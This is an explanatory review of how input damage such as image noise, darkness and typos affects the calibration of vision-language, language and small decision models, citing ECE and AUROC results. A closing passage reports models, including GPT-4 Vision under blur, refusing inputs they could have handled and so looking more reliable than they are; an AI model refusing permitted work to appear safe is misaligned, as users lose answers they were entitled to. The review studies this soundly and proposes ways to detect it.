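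Ensembles did best on photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't give a similar gain, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Brier score and ECE can rank methods differently. On the advertising records, the ensemble had the best median Brier score (0.366), but its median ECE of 0.100 was no better than the ordinary network's 0.097. Variational inference, which learns a range of values for each weight, did best on the digits, but the researchers found it difficult to use on larger datasets.

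### Models that answer questions about images

Many current models answer in words, so a tester can either ask for a confidence figure or read the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked three commercial models (GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus) for a figure. They added Gaussian noise, blur or JPEG compression to the images at five severities. On 36 fairly easy questions, every model's average confidence was above its accuracy, and ECE tended to rise with severity, though only slightly for blur and compression. On 29 harder questions, ECE rose clearly for all three kinds of damage. In one example, GPT-4 Vision was 95% confident that a sheep had a tag on its ear, but with mild noise added it was just as confident that there was nothing unusual.

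Those models are now well out of date, and the researchers could not access their token probabilities. Ferdous compared both kinds of confidence in two small open models, using 100 food photographs with four possible answers each. Qwen2-VL, with about 2 billion parameters, stated an average confidence between 87% and 90% in every condition. In the darkest images, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, which is no better than guessing, but its stated confidence was still 87%.

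Token probabilities did much better than stated confidence under most kinds of damage. Under strong glare, their AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.69. In the darkest images, it was only 0.62, with a 95% interval that included chance. The result for dark images is better supported because it is based on about 78 wrong answers, compared with about 13 for glare and only one for clean images, where the AUROC was 0.92. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model runs, since a confidence threshold would not catch these failures.

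Temperature scaling tuned on clean images again failed to carry over to dark ones. On clean images the model was 99% accurate but only about 90% confident, so the best setting was $T=0.5$, which raises confidence. This cut ECE from 0.090 to 0.002. On the darkest images, where the model was already far too confident, the same setting raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

Some newer benchmarks include calibration in an overall robustness score. *BRUCE* (2026), which tests scientific reasoning about images, counts the change in ECE as one of four components. If a model gives no usable confidence, the benchmark averages the other three. This favours a model whose calibration would have been its worst component, although the rule is meant to be neutral.

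### Language models and swapped letters

Language models are often too confident even on undamaged text. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that the average confidence of current commercial models exceeded their accuracy.

Typing errors can widen the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) tested LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On 400 GSM8K maths problems, swapping letters lowered its accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, while its average confidence fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.428 to 0.610, and AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 0.67 to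 0.58.

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE on damaged problems to 0.133 but left the AUROC at 0.58, because it lowered all the confidence scores without changing their order. A detector that Yadav and colleagues trained to recognise damaged text had a lower ECE, 0.012, but its AUROC was only 0.53. Like model C in the example above, it was only slightly better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones, although it could detect whether a question contained errors.

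Two conventional language models also became worse at ranking answers, with AUROC falling from 0.74 to 0.63 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.62 to 0.61 for Qwen2.5 7B. Each of these values has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Asking LLaDA the same question again and checking whether the answers agreed worked better than using its own confidence. One extra answer raised the AUROC to 0.71, and ten extra answers, which meant running the model eleven times, raised it to 0.84.

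Yadav and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence stays high because it turns a damaged question into a coherent one and solves that version consistently. Some of the apparent overconfidence could also come from swaps that changed a number and therefore the correct answer.

### An audit of small decision models

Typed decision models take a text, a question and a fixed list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Software can act on these probabilities, for example to route a message. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited seven open models and tested six of them on inputs with typing errors. The 450 inputs came from two tests of whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI and HANS) and a set of invented notes on emergency patients.

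The most severe setting, "20% typos", damages 20% of the content words with at least three letters, not 20% of the characters. For five-letter words, a per-character rate of about 4% would damage the same share of words. The flip rate in the table is the share of inputs on which the model's answer changed.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Change in accuracy, points | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
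| Laya | 0.42 billion | 77.6% | −4.9 | 7.8% |
| Tev1 | 0.8 billion | 73.6% | −9.8 | 16.0% |
| d1 | 3 billion | 92.4% | −11.3 | 13.6% |
| Tev1 | 4 billion | 94.7% | −3.3 | 8.0% |
| Nimble | 9 billion | 95.6% | −3.8 | 6.0% |
| Clef-Flash | 9 billion | 91.3% | −7.8 | 10.4% |

Delaunay concludes that robustness to typos improves steadily with model size, citing the drop from 16.0% to 6.0%. The full table only partly supports this, because the smallest model had the second-lowest flip rate and the two 9-billion-parameter models differed by 4.4 points. Comparing the two Tev1 models gives better evidence for an effect of size, since they belong to the same family.

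A flip isn't always a new error. The smaller Tev1 model changed 72 answers and got 44 fewer right, so between 44 and 58 of the flips turned a right answer into a wrong one. Some of the others may have turned a wrong answer into a right one. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a similar effect in image models, where heavy damage moves some wrong predictions towards the correct answer, and treats it as instability rather than recovery.

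Delaunay reports how typos changed calibration only for the smaller Tev1 model, with 150 inputs per dataset:

| Dataset | Change in accuracy, points | Change in ECE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | −12.0 | +0.049 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| HANS | −16.0 | +0.059 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Patient notes | −1.3 | −0.001 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

All three intervals include or reach zero, so the audit doesn't establish that typos harmed calibration. It doesn't rule out harm either, because an increase of 0.10 on e-SNLI would also fit the data. On HANS, the model was already overconfident on clean text. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence must have fallen by about 10 points when its accuracy fell by 16. That drop in confidence would be a partial warning of the lost accuracy, and much more useful than Qwen2-VL's confidence was in the dark.

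### Acting on a confidence threshold

A small loss of accuracy can matter if software relies on a fixed confidence threshold. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) chose thresholds on clean requests to a voice assistant so that at least 95% of accepted answers would be right. They did this with 1,000 different samples of clean requests, then applied the thresholds to requests with typos in 10% of the words, swapped words, and missing punctuation and accents. For Jev, a commercial decision model, accuracy on English requests fell from 96.1% to 94.8%. None of its thresholds missed the 95% target on clean requests, but 75% missed it on noisy ones. For a version of Laya that the researchers had trained further on such requests, the share rose from 0% to 97%.

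These percentages include even small shortfalls. In related tests on English requests, Jev's threshold accepted more than 99% of the clean requests, and 96.2% of those answers were right, so a loss of 1.3 points was enough to narrowly miss the target. Brom and Weigang recommend choosing thresholds on data with the same noise as the requests the system will receive.

High confidence also gave little protection against deliberately chosen typos. A search for the most damaging single typo in each of 200 Portuguese requests found one that changed the further-trained Laya's decision in 27.5% of them. In half of those cases, the model's original confidence was about 99.9% or more.

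### Scoring a model that may decline to answer

To score abstention, a tester sorts the answers from most to least confident and plots the error rate among the answered inputs against coverage, the share of inputs the model answers. In the machine-parts example, model B's error rate is 10% at 50% coverage and 30% at full coverage. Model A's error rate is 30% at every coverage level, because its confidence gives no reason to drop one answer before another.

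LLaDA answered 62.8% of the damaged maths problems incorrectly. Keeping only the more confident half of its answers reduced the error rate to 57.5%, whereas ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would have reduced it to about 26%. Yadav and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the model's internal values to predict which answers were right. Keeping the half that the classifier rated most likely to be right reduced the error rate to 49.5%, but the same approach helped on only five of eleven question sets.

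The area under this curve summarizes it in one number. A variant called E-AURC subtracts the area that a perfect ordering would have at the same accuracy, so it measures only the quality of the ordering. Delaunay reports E-AURC for undamaged text but not for text with typos, so it remains open how well the decision models' confidence identifies their errors in damaged text.

Calibration matters when someone has to choose a point on the curve. If a wrong answer costs $L$ and passing the input to a person costs $r$, the model should answer when its confidence $c$ satisfies

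$$(1-c)L<r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c>1-\frac{r}{L}.$$

If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 90%, and refer the case otherwise. But if damaged inputs make the model overconfident by 20 points, an answer given at 90% confidence has a 30% chance of being wrong instead of 10%.

A common objection to crediting abstention is that a model can look safe by refusing inputs it could have handled. Suppose one model answers all of 100 noisy photographs and gets 80 right. A second model could match that but refuses 60 and gets 38 of the other 40 right. Its accuracy on answered photographs is 95%, but its users receive 38 correct answers instead of 80. In an extreme case from Brom and Weigang's study, where models rated the truth of political claims on a six-level scale, no threshold rule accepted any answers, so every accuracy target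 counted as met.

Refusals may have affected the 2025 image results too. Borszukovszki and colleagues left refused questions out of accuracy and ECE because they regard refusing a badly distorted image as desirable. Under blur, GPT-4 Vision refused far more often than the other two models and had the lowest ECE. Some of that advantage may come from skipping images it would have got wrong. Refusals can't explain all the differences in ECE, because the three models refused about equally often under Gaussian noise and still had different ECE values.

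Comparing models at the same coverage (the share of inputs they answer) removes much of the advantage a model gains by refusing inputs. If a model declines in words, a tester can ask again and require a best guess, which shows how many of the refused inputs it could have handled. Showing the refused images to people would also help to tell justified refusals from unnecessary ones.
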